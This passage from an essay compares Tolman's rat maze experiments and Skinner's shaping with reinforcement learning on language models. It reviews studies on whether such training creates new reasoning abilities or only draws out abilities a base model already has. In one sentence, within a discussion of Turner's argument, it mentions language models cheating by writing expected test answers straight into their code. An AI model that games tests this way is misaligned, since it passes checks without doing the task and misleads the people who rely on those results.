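Introductory psychology courses often tell a simpler story, in which the maze experiments refuted behaviourism and Tolman left it. Lumen Learning's *Other Types of Learning* tells students that Tolman found rats use cognitive maps to navigate a maze. Robert Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, reviewed 48 introductory textbooks and found several persistent errors, including the claims that the experiments proved beyond doubt that learning needs no reinforcement, that behavioural theories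 could not explain the results, and that the cognitive map was the only explanation. Hull's formula alone refutes the second claim. Abramson (2013), in *Problems of Teaching the Behaviorist Perspective in the Cognitive Revolution*, argues that such errors survive partly because textbooks present only the most extreme behaviourists and leave out figures such as Hull and Tolman.

Tolman's attack on stimulus-response theory was part of a dispute among behaviourists. According to *Place vs. Response Learning*, he told students that an O for "organism" belonged between the S and the R, and that the R should be a B for "behavior", which made it the "SOB" theory. Delmore traces his side of the dispute to 1922, when Tolman called for a behaviourism that would be more than physiology. He wrote the 1948 paper on cognitive maps as a lecture for a general audience at Berkeley, and rarely mentioned the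 maps again. In 1959 he described the beliefs and expectancies in his theories as "merely an aid to thinking" that helped him predict behaviour.

Delmore also thinks that Tolman never meant the maps as representations inside the rat. That is harder to accept, because the 1948 paper says that something like a map "gets established in the rat's brain". Delmore takes such language as metaphor, and the 1959 statement supports him. Either way, Tolman continued to work as a behaviourist, and his argument about latent learning doesn't require a literal map. To say that a rat knew the route on day 10 can mean that it would have run well if it had expected food, which is the kind of disposition Ryle described.

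### Food and training rewards

The comparison between the rat and the language model breaks down over what happens when the reward arrives. Tolman and Honzik's rats saw, smelled and ate the food. The next day they could act on what they had found. In RLVR, the reward for an answer does not normally appear in anything the model reads. It goes into a rule for changing the parameters, which in its simplest form is

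Δθ = α · R(x, y) · ∇ log p(y|x)

Here θ stands for the parameters, α is the step size, and the last term is the direction of change that makes answer y to question x more likely. A rewarded answer changes the parameters slightly, but the model has no memory of receiving a reward.

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, builds on this difference to question the common assumption that a model trained by reward will want reward. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting the reward. In 2023, Turner added a note limiting the argument to methods that adjust a model's behaviour directly from its rewards, such as the widely used algorithm PPO. Writing later as TurnTrout, Turner denied that cheating by language models refutes the argument, because a model that writes the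 expected test answers straight into its code has found an unintended solution rather than sought reward for its own sake.

Models do not perceive the training reward as a rat perceives food, whether or not Turner is right about what models come to want. Some models do perceive other feedback. A model writing a program may run tests, read that two have failed and correct its code. Those results are part of its input, so it can use them immediately, as the rat uses its discovery of food. The reward that later changes the model's parameters is separate from these results, even when the training program calculates it from the same tests.

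Food on day 11 is therefore more like a prompt than like reinforcement learning. A prompt changes the model's situation but not its parameters, and the model can immediately use abilities it already had. The comparison is imperfect, because the rat still remembers the food the next day, whereas a prompt has no effect once the text is gone. Reinforcement learning is closer to Hull's picture of reward strengthening a response, even if the model could already produce that response.

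This matters for the second step of Tolman's argument. If a new prompt makes a base model solve a problem, and the prompt contains neither the answer nor the method, the model must have had the ability already. But if the model improves after a few rounds of reinforcement learning, its parameters have changed, and the speed of the improvement does not show whether those changes taught it anything.

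## How much a base model can already do

Researchers have tried three ways to find out how much of the gain from RLVR was available before training: prompting the base model, sampling many answers to the same question, and finding a better way to choose among the answers it might give.

### Many attempts at one problem

A language model picks each token partly at random, so one wrong answer does not show that it cannot solve a problem. Researchers therefore use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. For k = 1 this is ordinary accuracy. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

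pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers have to estimate pass@k. Drawing k answers once and checking whether any is right would leave too much to luck. Instead they draw a larger number of answers, n, count the correct ones, c, and calculate

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers that are all wrong. The fraction is the share of groups of k that contain no correct answer. In the earlier example, a model made sixteen attempts at 347 × 28 and got four right. There are 1,820 ways to choose four of those attempts, and 495 of them contain only wrong answers. The estimate of pass@4 is 1 − 495/1,820, or about 73%.

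This estimator is unbiased, meaning it is right on average, because every group of k answers is a fair sample of k attempts and the formula averages over all such groups. Putting the observed success rate of 4/16 into the first formula would give only 68%. That shortcut is too low on average, because underestimating p raises (1 − p)^k by more than an equal overestimate lowers it.

A base model can score lower than its trained version with one attempt per problem but higher with many, if a problem counts as solved when any attempt succeeds. Suppose the base model has a 2% chance of solving each problem on each attempt, while the trained version always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest. The trained model scores 60% however many attempts it gets. The base model's expected score after k attempts is 1 − 0.98^k, which rises from 2% at k = 1 to above 60% at k = 46 and 73% at k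 = 64. The trained model is the better choice for someone who wants a single answer, although the base model can solve problems that the trained one cannot.

### Where base models overtake trained ones

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, looked for this crossover in real models. For mathematics, they compared four base models (Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion) to versions that another team had trained by RLVR on school and competition problems. The six benchmarks ranged from GSM8K, which contains grade-school word problems, to the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard competition for school pupils. They drew up to 1,024 answers per problem and gave the base models no worked examples.

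The trained models were ahead at k = 1, but the base models gained faster as k increased and overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the largest base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. Yue and colleagues also tested two trained models known for strong AIME results, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B. These started with a lead of nearly 30 points, but their base models eventually passed them too. Programming problems and mathematics problems with pictures gave similar curves, although the starting models in those tests had already received some fine-tuning.

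The models also solved mostly the same problems before and after training. The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which were among the 23. In one batch of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the starting model had solved 19 of those.

Yue and colleagues then measured how likely the base model was to write the trained model's solutions. They used perplexity, which is lower the more predictable a text is to a model. The trained model's solutions were about as predictable to the base model as the more predictable of the base model's own solutions. They checked only two AIME problems, so this is much weaker evidence than the curves.

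They concluded that RLVR had made the models better at finding solutions already within the base model's range. For comparison, they tested a distilled model, one fine-tuned on solutions written by a stronger model. Its pass@k curve stayed clearly above its base model's throughout, so pass@k can detect a wider range when training produces one.

Some of their results fit the conclusion less well than others. In one experiment, they trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level problems. They then tested it on other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. The table gives the percentages solved.

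| Training steps | Omni-MATH, k = 1 | Omni-MATH, k = 256 | MATH500, k = 1 | MATH500, k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

After 150 steps the trained model was still ahead of the base model on MATH500 at k = 256. The same was true of the models that Yue and colleagues trained with five other reinforcement learning algorithms, and three of those five also matched or slightly beat the base model on Omni-MATH. So brief training did not clearly narrow what the model could solve. Longer training did, but by step 450 the model had gone through its 2,000 problems about 29 times, and this repetition may explain part of the decline. Yue and colleagues left open whether much larger training runs would outperform the base model.

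### Lucky guesses

Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Someone guessing uniformly at random has a 64% chance (1 − 0.999^1024) of being right at least once in 1,024 tries. One correct answer in that many tries therefore proves little about whether a model can solve the problem, unless someone also checks the working. The problem is much worse for multiple-choice tests, where ten random guesses among four options include the right one 94% of the time.

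*INFUSER* (2026) excludes purely multiple-choice tests for this reason. It compares an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model with a version trained by a method in which the model helps generate its own training. The trained version stayed ahead on four mathematics benchmarks at every k up to 128, but on a general reasoning benchmark the base model caught up at k = 4. The crossover can come very early, or not at all within the number of attempts researchers can practically run.

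Yue and colleagues answered the objection about guessing by reading solutions to the hardest problems each model had solved, those it got right in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model had solved 25 such problems in GSM8K, and 24 of them had at least one fully sound solution. For AIME, they first removed problems that the model could occasionally answer without working. They then found sound solutions to five of the six hardest remaining problems, excluding a seventh where the reasoning skipped steps. The trained model did about as well, with 23 out of 25 on GSM8K and four out of six on AIME. Guessing also cannot easily explain the programming results, because a program has to pass a whole set of tests.

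*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) is less favourable to base models. It introduces CoT-Pass@K, a stricter measure that counts an answer only if the reasoning is also correct. Another language model checks each piece of reasoning several times. The paper's examples show base models often reaching the right number through flawed reasoning, which inflates their ordinary pass@k.

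The two findings are compatible, because a model can produce many flawed solutions and still produce a sound one. But six AIME problems are too few to show how common this is. Automatic checking can also mislead, because a checker that wrongly accepts one flawed solution in a hundred will probably accept at least one if it is given a few hundred of them.

### What a rare success shows

Sampling can show that a model can produce a correct answer, but not that it can't. A model that fails 1,024 times in a row could still succeed on up to about 0.3% of attempts, at 95% confidence. This applies to trained models too, so the trained model may have lost the ability to solve the four AIME problems that only the base model solved, or it may just solve them more rarely.

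A more basic objection is that one success in hundreds of attempts is not an ability. Ryle judged a marksman by further shots, and someone who hits the bull's-eye once in 250 tries is a bad shot. At large k, pass@k hides the difference between occasional and reliable success. A model that succeeds on one attempt in twenty and a model that succeeds every time both score almost 100% at k = 256. *LUMOS* (2026) notes more generally that pass@k does not reflect how a model spreads its probability over different answers.

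Yue and colleagues can reply that they use pass@k to find the limits of a model's reasoning, not to judge how useful the model is. They can also point out that a sound solution is unlikely to be a lucky guess, because it may contain dozens of steps and chance rarely gets them all right. A model that writes such a solution must be able to carry out each step, even if it usually chooses the wrong steps.

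This reply works for the reach claim, which is about what a model can produce within a budget, but less well for ability in the ordinary sense, which includes some reliability. A base model that gives one good answer and 255 bad ones usually can't identify the good one, so somebody else has to check them all.

### Trained performance without training

If a base model has the right steps available but chooses badly among them, a better way of choosing should improve its answers without any reward. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this with a method called power sampling. Where p(y) is the probability that the base model gives to a complete answer y, they sampled answers in proportion to

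p(y)^α

with α = 4. An answer that was originally twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. The method uses only the base model's own probabilities, without a reward or an answer key.

Lowering the temperature, a standard sampling setting, makes likely tokens even likelier. This resembles power sampling but acts on one token at a time. Suppose a solution can start in two ways. Start A has one possible continuation, which gives a complete answer with a probability of 40%. Start B has two, each giving a complete answer with a probability of 30%. B is the more likely first step, at 60% to 40%, and lowering the temperature to the equivalent of α = 4 chooses it 84% of the time. Power sampling compares the complete answers and chooses A 61% of the time. It therefore avoids some first steps that are likely in themselves but don't lead to any highly likely answer.

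Nobody can list all possible answers, so Karan and Du approximated the method. The model writes a block of text, goes back to a random point and rewrites everything after it. One of the two versions is then kept, using a formula that compares their probabilities. The model does this ten times per block and generates almost nine times as much text as usual.

A Qwen2.5 model specialised in mathematics solved 49.6% of MATH500 on the first attempt with ordinary sampling, 74.8% with power sampling and 78.5% after reinforcement learning. Lowering the temperature alone raised the score to 69.0%, so most of power sampling's gain did not depend on comparing whole answers. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, power sampling scored 57.3% and the trained model 53.7%, though the training had used only mathematics. With a third model, Phi-3.5-mini, power sampling scored 73.2% on HumanEval and the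 trained version 13.4%, but this comparison means little because the training had made Phi worse at programming.

Faster versions of the method followed. *Power-SMC* (2026) matched or beat the original in 13 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. In *Sample Where You Struggle*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that power sampling changes the model's behaviour mainly at a few points where its prediction of what comes next is uncertain. They reduced computation by rewriting only around those points.

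A much less demanding intervention is to choose the answer's first word. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (October 2026) supplied the first two tokens of each answer and let the base model write the rest. They listed 20 openings that the model was already likely to use and tried each on 30 practice problems. They kept the opening that made repeated attempts agree most often on a final answer, so they did not need to know the correct answers.

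For Olmo-3-7B, a model whose training data is public, the best opening was a full stop, a blank line and "Okay". It raised the score on MATH500 from 42% to 78%, while a version trained by reinforcement learning scored 75%. For Qwen3-14B, the opening "Alright," raised the score from 72% to 87%, about the same score as reinforcement learning produced. Reinforcement learning also made these openings more common, raising the probability of Olmo's from 0.14 to 0.65 and of Qwen's from 0.04 to 0.58. The openings made answers longer too, but length alone does not explain the gain, since some other openings led to even longer answers and lower scores.

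Although "Okay" contains no advice about mathematics, Olmo had learned what tends to follow it, because the word began 83% of the machine-written examples of step-by-step reasoning in the last part of its pretraining. Wang and colleagues confirmed this by repeating that stage with "okay" replaced by "chicken". When answers started with "Chicken", the retrained model scored 37.2% on MATH500, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the unedited text.

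Since these openings contain neither the answer nor the method, the base models must already have been able to solve the extra problems. Wang and colleagues distinguish what a model can do from what it is likely to do, which is close to Tolman's distinction between learning and performance. But they found no effective opening for Llama-3.1-8B, and the openings may work especially well in models that have seen many examples of reasoning that begin similarly.

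### Help from the trained model

Other experiments let the trained model guide the base model as it writes. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) studied thinking models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. They used the thinking model's internal activity to sort the sentences of this reasoning into 5 to 15 kinds, such as checking a result or going back to an earlier step. For each kind, they found a change to the base model's internal activity that would produce it. As the base model wrote, they made each change when the thinking model's activity indicated that kind of sentence.

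For four models trained by reinforcement learning, this hybrid closed about 76% of the gap between the base model and the thinking model on three mathematics benchmarks, while changing how only 5 to 12% of tokens were processed. With the largest model, the score on GSM8K rose from 69.5% to 95.5%, close to the thinking model's 97.2%. On the harder MATH500, it rose from 61.1% to 81.8%, well short of the thinking model's 95.8%. For four distilled models, the hybrid closed only 11% of the gap on average. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use forms of reasoning it already has, whereas distillation teaches new forms. They add that the low figure for distilled models may partly reflect the limits of their method.

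Their result partly supports the machinery claim, that training changes when a model uses its procedures and not the procedures themselves. The support is only partial because they fitted the changes to the thinking model's own text and used that model to set the timing. The difference is also larger than the word "when" may suggest, because knowing when to check a result or abandon an approach is a large part of being good at mathematics, and the base models did not have that knowledge in a usable form.

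Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared several of these explanations on the same models and problems. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base by RLVR and tested it on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, after removing duplicates of the 2022 and 2023 problems from the training set. Training raised the score on the first attempt from 10.0% to 19.3%. For each intervention on the base model, they calculated how much of this gain it recovered:

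recovery = (score with the intervention − base score) / (trained score − base score)

Power sampling recovered essentially none of it. On the problems from 2022 to 2024 it scored 10.0%, the same as ordinary sampling. On those from 2025 it scored 13.8%, against 9.6% for ordinary sampling, but always choosing the most likely token did about as well, at 13.3%. With power sampling, more of the answers got stuck in repetition or never reached a conclusion. On the easier MATH500, power sampling raised the score by 2.4 points, while training raised it by 13.3. The base model already scored 71.1% on MATH500 because Zhang and colleagues used a fairly low temperature for ordinary sampling. Lowering the temperature had accounted for most of the gain in Karan and Du's experiment.

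They then combined the two models into a hybrid. The base model samples each token as usual unless the two models' most likely next tokens differ, in which case the hybrid uses the trained model's most likely token. These substituted tokens made up only about 4% of the text, yet the hybrid scored 18.4% and recovered 90.5% of the gain.

Every answer from the hybrid began with "Alright", so Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of that word alone. They supplied it and let the base model write the rest without help. The table includes this test and several others.

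| Method, on 120 AIME problems | Correct on first attempt |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| The same, with the base model's own most likely token wherever the two models disagree | 14.7% |
| Hybrid with borrowed tokens | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |
| Base model, with "Wait" inserted by a fixed rule | 4.5% |

One word recovered 35% of the gain, and the later borrowed tokens added another 5.2 points. Using the base model's most likely token at the same places added much less, so most of the later benefit came from the specific tokens the trained model supplied. Inserting "Wait" was meant to copy the trained model's visible habit of often stopping to check its work, but the rule inserted it at the wrong moments and did harm. In the successful answers to 19 problems that the base model had failed 16 times, about three quarters of the borrowed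 tokens were ordinary changes of wording, and very few were words like "Wait".

The 35% is much less than Wang and colleagues achieved with a similar word, but they used other models, allowed answers almost four times as long and compared their results with different training runs. The share of a gain that one word can recover also depends on how much the training added beyond a better opening.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison with up to 256 attempts per problem, in a separate run with slightly different scores.

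| Attempts per problem (k) | 1 | 16 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 52.5% | 61.6% |
| Trained model | 19.8% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 57.1% | 61.4% |
| Hybrid | 19.0% | 41.7% | 54.7% | 61.0% | 67.5% |

The base model caught up with the trained one somewhere between 128 and 256 attempts, as Yue and colleagues would predict. But answers were graded only on the final number, and random guessing would find the correct answer to an AIME problem about 23% of the time in 256 attempts. The base model also gave more varied answers than the trained model, so luck probably helped it more. At 256 attempts, the hybrid's lead over the trained model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model narrowly misses significance.

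The share of borrowed tokens measures how much of the text differs, and a small part of the text can contain everything that the training taught. The 4% therefore does not show that the base model already had 96% of the ability. In the multiplication example, suppose the base model answers 347 × 28 with 9,616 and the trained model answers 9,716, and each digit is one token. Borrowing the one digit that differs would recover the whole gain, although the base model had not worked out the correct answer.

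In the AIME experiment, the 4% of tokens borrowed from the trained model come to about 250 in an average answer. The trained model chose both the places and the words, so the hybrid's success shows what the two models can do together. Even if the base model gave each borrowed token a probability of 0.3, it would choose all 250 by itself only about once in 10¹³¹ attempts. This understates its chances, since many of the changes were paraphrases and other wordings would have worked as well, but nobody knows how many of the 250 mattered.

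The experiment does not show that the base model lacked the ability either. Zhang and colleagues say that their results do not establish that training created solutions unavailable to the base model. The test with "Alright" is easier to interpret, because the same word before 120 different problems gives no information about how to solve any of them. The word came from the trained model, but the base model wrote everything after it.

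## Whether reward can build an ability the learner lacked

Researchers can sample a base model to find abilities it already has, but they cannot prove that it lacks one, however many samples fail. Some people therefore argue from the nature of reward. A trainer can reward only what the learner does, so something other than reward has to produce each behaviour the first time. For example, a rat has to press a lever for some other reason before a pellet can reward it for pressing. They conclude that reward selects among existing behaviours and does not create new ones.

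### The selection argument in numbers

For language models the argument has an exact form. Suppose training maximises the average reward minus a penalty for leaving the base model:

E[R(x, y)] − β · KL(q‖p₀)

Here p₀ is the base model's distribution of answers and q is the trained model's. KL, a standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another, is the average of log(q/p₀) over the trained model's answers. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* finds the best q by setting the derivative to zero for each answer:

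R(x, y) − β[log(q/p₀) + 1] − λ = 0

The constant λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for q gives the earlier formula, in which q is proportional to p₀ · exp(R/β).

In the earlier example, with β = 0.1 and a reward of 1, the formula raised a success rate of one in 1,000 to about 96%. But an answer with a probability of zero stays at zero, however weak the penalty, because the formula only multiplies p₀ by a factor.

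The formula also preserves the proportions among correct responses. If the base model reaches 9,716 by long multiplication nine times as often as by a shortcut, so does the trained model. All the information about how to solve the problem comes from p₀.

But a softmax never gives any string a probability of exactly zero. In practice the argument can only apply to answers so rare that training never samples them, and an answer that is too rare to be sampled at first may become common enough later. The formula also assumes that the probability of each answer can change independently. A real model uses the same parameters for every answer to every question, so rewarding one answer changes the chances of others, including some the model has never produced.

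There is evidence that real training departs from the formula. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proves that the ideal update never lowers the chance of a correct answer, so it can't reduce pass@k for any k. Yet the trained models tested in the paper had stopped solving many problems that their starting models could solve. If real training can lose abilities that the ideal update would have kept, a proof about the ideal update can't show that real training never adds new ones.

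### Shaping

Skinner answered the selection argument by saying that a trainer need not wait for the finished act. To teach a pigeon to peck a spot on the wall, the trainer first gives it food for turning slightly towards the spot. Once the bird does this often, the trainer feeds it only for moving towards the spot, then for coming closer, then for putting its head forward, and finally for touching the spot with its beak. Skinner called this shaping by successive approximation. He reported that it usually takes two or three minutes with a hungry bird that is used to the food tray, whereas a trainer who waits for the first complete peck may wait days or weeks.

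A pigeon can earn food only for movements it already makes, but each reward shifts the whole range of its movements. If it gets food for raising its head a little higher than usual, it soon holds its head higher on average, and its highest movements are then higher than any it made before. The trainer can then reward these new movements.

Rewarding one step at a time can greatly reduce the number of tries needed. Suppose a task takes five steps in a row and the learner has a 5% chance of getting each one right. It will complete all five about once in 3.2 million tries (0.05⁵), so a trainer who rewards only the complete sequence will wait that long, on average, for the first success. A trainer who rewards the first step will see it after about 20 tries. Once the learner does that step reliably, the second takes about another 20, as does each later step. The five first successes take about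 100 tries in all, plus the practice needed to make each step reliable. However, the trainer has to recognise a good first step before it has led to anything.

Ordinary RLVR doesn't reward intermediate steps, because the program checks only the final answer. Setlur and Kumar, of Carnegie Mellon University, compared it with a method that also rewards useful steps. They looked at hard problems that a supervised fine-tuned model had failed to solve in 256 attempts each. Training on final answers rarely helped, but a model trained with step rewards solved many of the problems. The base model might have solved some of them with thousands of attempts, so the result doesn't prove that these solutions were entirely new to it.

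Setlur and Kumar think final-answer rewards can also build something new if they encourage a model to chain its skills. If a model is better at checking solutions than at finding them, attempts in which it checks and revises more often will succeed more often, so training makes such attempts more common and longer. Eventually the model may carry out a long series of revisions that the base model would almost never have sustained.

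Skinner compared reinforcement to natural selection. Biologists credit selection with building the eye, even though it doesn't produce mutations, because it preserves small improvements that later mutations can add to. According to *Behavior and the General Evolutionary Process*, John Staddon and Virginia Simmelhag developed the comparison in 1971 by distinguishing principles of variation, which produce new forms of behaviour, from principles of selection. Thorndike and Skinner both thought the environment selected among an animal's acts, and *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection* adds that neither thought of the animal as an intelligent agent making that choice.

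The comparison supports part of the selection argument, since selection needs a continuing supply of variants. Mutation continues however well adapted a species becomes, but a language model's variants come from its own random sampling, which training can make less varied. Wu and colleagues measured how evenly a model's 32 attempts at a problem were spread over different final answers. In all their comparisons, reinforcement learning concentrated the answers on fewer alternatives. That is desirable when the favoured answer is right, but it leaves fewer alternatives for reward to reinforce when that answer is wrong.

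Skinner also admitted that the peck seems to appear ready-made instead of developing from the head movements. He suggested that the pigeon had either learned to peck earlier in life or inherited the movement. So even in his own example, shaping built a new performance partly from a movement the pigeon could already make.

### Pigeons that combined two lessons

In 1917, Wolfgang Köhler reported that chimpanzees sometimes solved problems suddenly after a pause. Psychologists cited this as evidence that problem-solving need not involve trial and error. In *'Insight' in the pigeon*, Epstein, Kirshnit and colleagues (1984) gave pigeons one of Köhler's problems, in which a banana hangs out of reach and a box stands some distance away.

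The pigeons had first learned the parts of the solution separately. Tufts University's *"Insight" in the Pigeon?* describes how they got food for pushing a box to a green spot and, on other occasions, for standing on a box already in place and pecking a plastic banana above it. In the test, the box stood at the side of the chamber and there was no green spot. Each bird stretched towards the banana and turned back and forth between it and the box. Then, rather suddenly, it pushed the box towards the banana, stopped underneath, climbed onto the box and pecked the banana. The three birds took 49, 67 and 101 seconds. Epstein (1984) notes in *Pigeons Canaries and Problem Solving* that the study included 11 pigeons, and that all three with the relevant training solved the problem the first time they faced it.

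Cook and Fowler (2014) say that the birds superficially seem to understand how the box would help them reach the banana. In Epstein's simpler explanation, given in *Spontaneous Interconnection of Four Repertoires* (1987), the sight of the box and the banana together prompted both of the acts the bird had learned, and the competition between them caused its apparent confusion. As the bird pushed the box closer to the banana, the scene came to resemble the one in which it had learned to climb and peck, which cued it to stop pushing and climb.

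The birds first combined the acts before they had been rewarded for doing so, so the selection argument is right that something else produced the combination. But rewards had taught the birds the separate acts, and without this training they would have had nothing suitable to combine. The experiment doesn't show whether reward can also teach combining to a learner that doesn't do it by itself.

### Teaching a model to combine functions

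Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested whether reward can build an ability the learner lacked. They wrote 25 small functions that change a string of characters, and gave them meaningless names so that a model could not guess what they did. For instance, func_16 removes any character that repeats the one before it, and func_15 puts marks around each character. Given "aab", func_16 returns "ab", which func_15 turns into "«a»«b»". In the opposite order, the result is "«a»«a»«b»", because the marks separate the two a's before func_16 can remove one.

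Yuan and colleagues first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the functions one at a time. The model wrote solutions with the definitions provided, and they then trained it on the correct solutions with the definitions removed. In the second stage, the problems included only function names, as in func_15(func_16("aab")). They trained the model on combinations from one group of functions and tested it on combinations from another, so it could not succeed by memorising particular pairs.

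| Second-stage training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Under 25% | Near 0% |
| Supervised training on correct solutions to pairs | 15% | At most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

Success with four functions also rose from about 1% to 15%, although the model had trained on nothing longer than pairs. Extra attempts did not let the starting model catch up. With five functions, the trained model's lead grew from 4 percentage points at one attempt to about 25 at 1,024. (This was a version that had trained on a mixture of single functions and pairs.)

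The model's errors also changed. On three-function problems, more than half of the starting model's answers ignored the combination, for example by analysing only one function, and more than a third misread how the functions fitted together. After reinforcement learning on pairs of functions, the model never ignored the combination, and most of its remaining mistakes came from working out a single function incorrectly.

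The training also helped with a different task, Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A model that had learned the basics of Countdown solved about 17% of problems with three numbers. After reinforcement learning on string functions, including pairs of functions, it solved 35%. The same training on single functions raised the score only to about 20%, and a model that had never learned the basics failed completely.

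A sceptic can reply that the reward still had something to select. The starting model solved many two-function problems when given enough attempts, and it began solving longer combinations once training had made those successes common. Llama's pretraining data also included a great deal of computer code, where nested functions are common. The first stage then trained the model only on single functions, which may have made it tend to stop after one. In that case, reinforcement learning may have restored an old skill. The improvement on Countdown would also fit this explanation.

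Reinforcement learning probably taught the model something about combining functions that it could not previously use. If the model had only needed a reminder to combine functions, supervised training on correct examples should have been enough, but after that training it still solved only 15% of new pairs. The evidence is less clear for ordinary reasoning, where nobody can list the component skills or be sure what pretraining included. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial tasks may not reflect that complexity.

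### Better steps, longer solutions

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* that a model can gain an ability without learning anything about how to combine steps. A model that gets each of five independent steps right 30% of the time completes all five 0.24% of the time (0.3⁵). Raising each step's reliability to 70%, a little more than double, raises the rate for all five to 16.8% (0.7⁵), about 69 times as high.

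To test this, they invented four systems of symbolic arithmetic. In one, a state consists of three letters, and combining two states means adding the alphabet positions of their corresponding letters, counting A as 0 and starting again at A after Z. For example, combining A, C, Z with B, B, C gives B, D, B. They trained several Qwen, Llama and Gemma models by RLVR only on single operations, then tested them on 800 problems that needed two to five operations.

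A problem counted as impossible if the model failed it 128 times in a row, and as solvable if at least 12.5% of attempts succeeded. Training moved 22.6% of the impossible problems into the solvable group, where the average success rate was about 60%. Success on whole problems also correlated with the product of the success rates on the separate steps (0.69 to 0.96).

One objection is that 128 attempts are too few. A model with a 0.24% chance of success will fail 128 times in a row about 73% of the time, but it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,024 attempts. The paper's five-step example was never out of reach by the standard of 10,000 attempts used earlier for the reach claim. Wang, Li and colleagues also accept that the training may add no new knowledge. They call the result a new ability because they define ability by how often the model succeeds.

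That definition is reasonable for long tasks. A model that gets each of 20 steps right 30% of the time would complete the task about once in 29 billion attempts. At 70% per step it would succeed about once in 1,250 attempts, and at 95% more than a third of the time. No practical amount of sampling would find a solution at the 30% rate, even though the model could already do each step some of the time. Making those steps more reliable therefore does change what the model can achieve.

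This seems to contradict Yuan and colleagues' finding that training on single functions barely improved performance on combinations. The results probably differ because the models lacked different abilities. Yuan and colleagues' model got about 90% of single functions right after that training, so it should have solved about 73% of the three-function problems if it had carried out the three functions in a row. It solved almost none, because it was not combining them. The models in the later experiment could apparently chain operations but made too many mistakes in each one.

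The training also made some Llama and Gemma models worse at particular operations they had already mastered, while Qwen models lost much less. Wang, Li and colleagues say this happens because training maximises the average reward, so it can make an update that improves performance on many problems even if it worsens performance on a few.

### Problems the starting model never solved

ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) is the best-known attempt to show new abilities outside such artificial experiments. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for unusually long on a wide range of tasks. The penalty kept the model close to a reference model, which they periodically replaced with a more recent version of the model being trained. They reported that the trained model always succeeded on some tasks that the starting model failed however many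 attempts it had.

Wu and colleagues tested the claim again with far more attempts. Four of the researchers, including Liu, had also worked on ProRL. The tasks below come from a collection of automatically generated puzzles. In graph colouring, for example, the model must colour 20 points so that no two connected points share a colour.

| Task | Starting model, one attempt | ProRL, one attempt | Most attempts tested | Starting model | ProRL |
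|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring, 20 points | 0% | 88% | 4,096 | 90% | 100% |
| Dice | 0% | 18% | 8,192 | 100% | 100% |
| Boxnet | 2% | 10% | 16,384 | 35% | 49% |
| Family relationships | 14% | 84% | 1,024 | 100% | 88% |

The starting model at first seemed unable to solve the graph colouring problems, but it had solved nine tenths of them by 4,096 attempts. Dice shows the same pattern. ProRL kept a clear lead on boxnet, but the starting model overtook it on family relationships. Across 3,404 questions in mathematics, science, programming and other subjects, the second version of ProRL solved 48 that the starting model did not, but missed 175 that the starting model solved.

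So ProRL made many rare successes common and probably added a few new ones, but it also lost others. Some of the losses may be less serious than they look. A question about family relationships presumably has a short answer such as "aunt", and a model that guesses 1,024 times will probably guess it. Lucky guesses are less likely to explain success at graph colouring, since the model has to choose a suitable colour for all 20 points at once.

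A supporter of ProRL can also argue that a model lacks an ability in the ordinary sense if it needs thousands of attempts, and that most people would call raising its success rate from 0% to 88% learning. That is fair, but the original claim was the stronger one that no amount of sampling would find a solution, and the longer tests contradict it for graph colouring and dice.

The starting model was not strictly a base model either, because it had already learned to reason from a stronger model's solutions, which brought in outside information. In another comparison, Wu and colleagues trained the same model on the same mathematics problems, once with supervised fine-tuning and once with reinforcement learning. With 256 attempts per question on the Minerva benchmark, the supervised version solved 67%, the reinforcement version 55%, and the starting model 63%. With one attempt, the reinforcement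 version solved 41% and the supervised version 36%.

### Starting from random play

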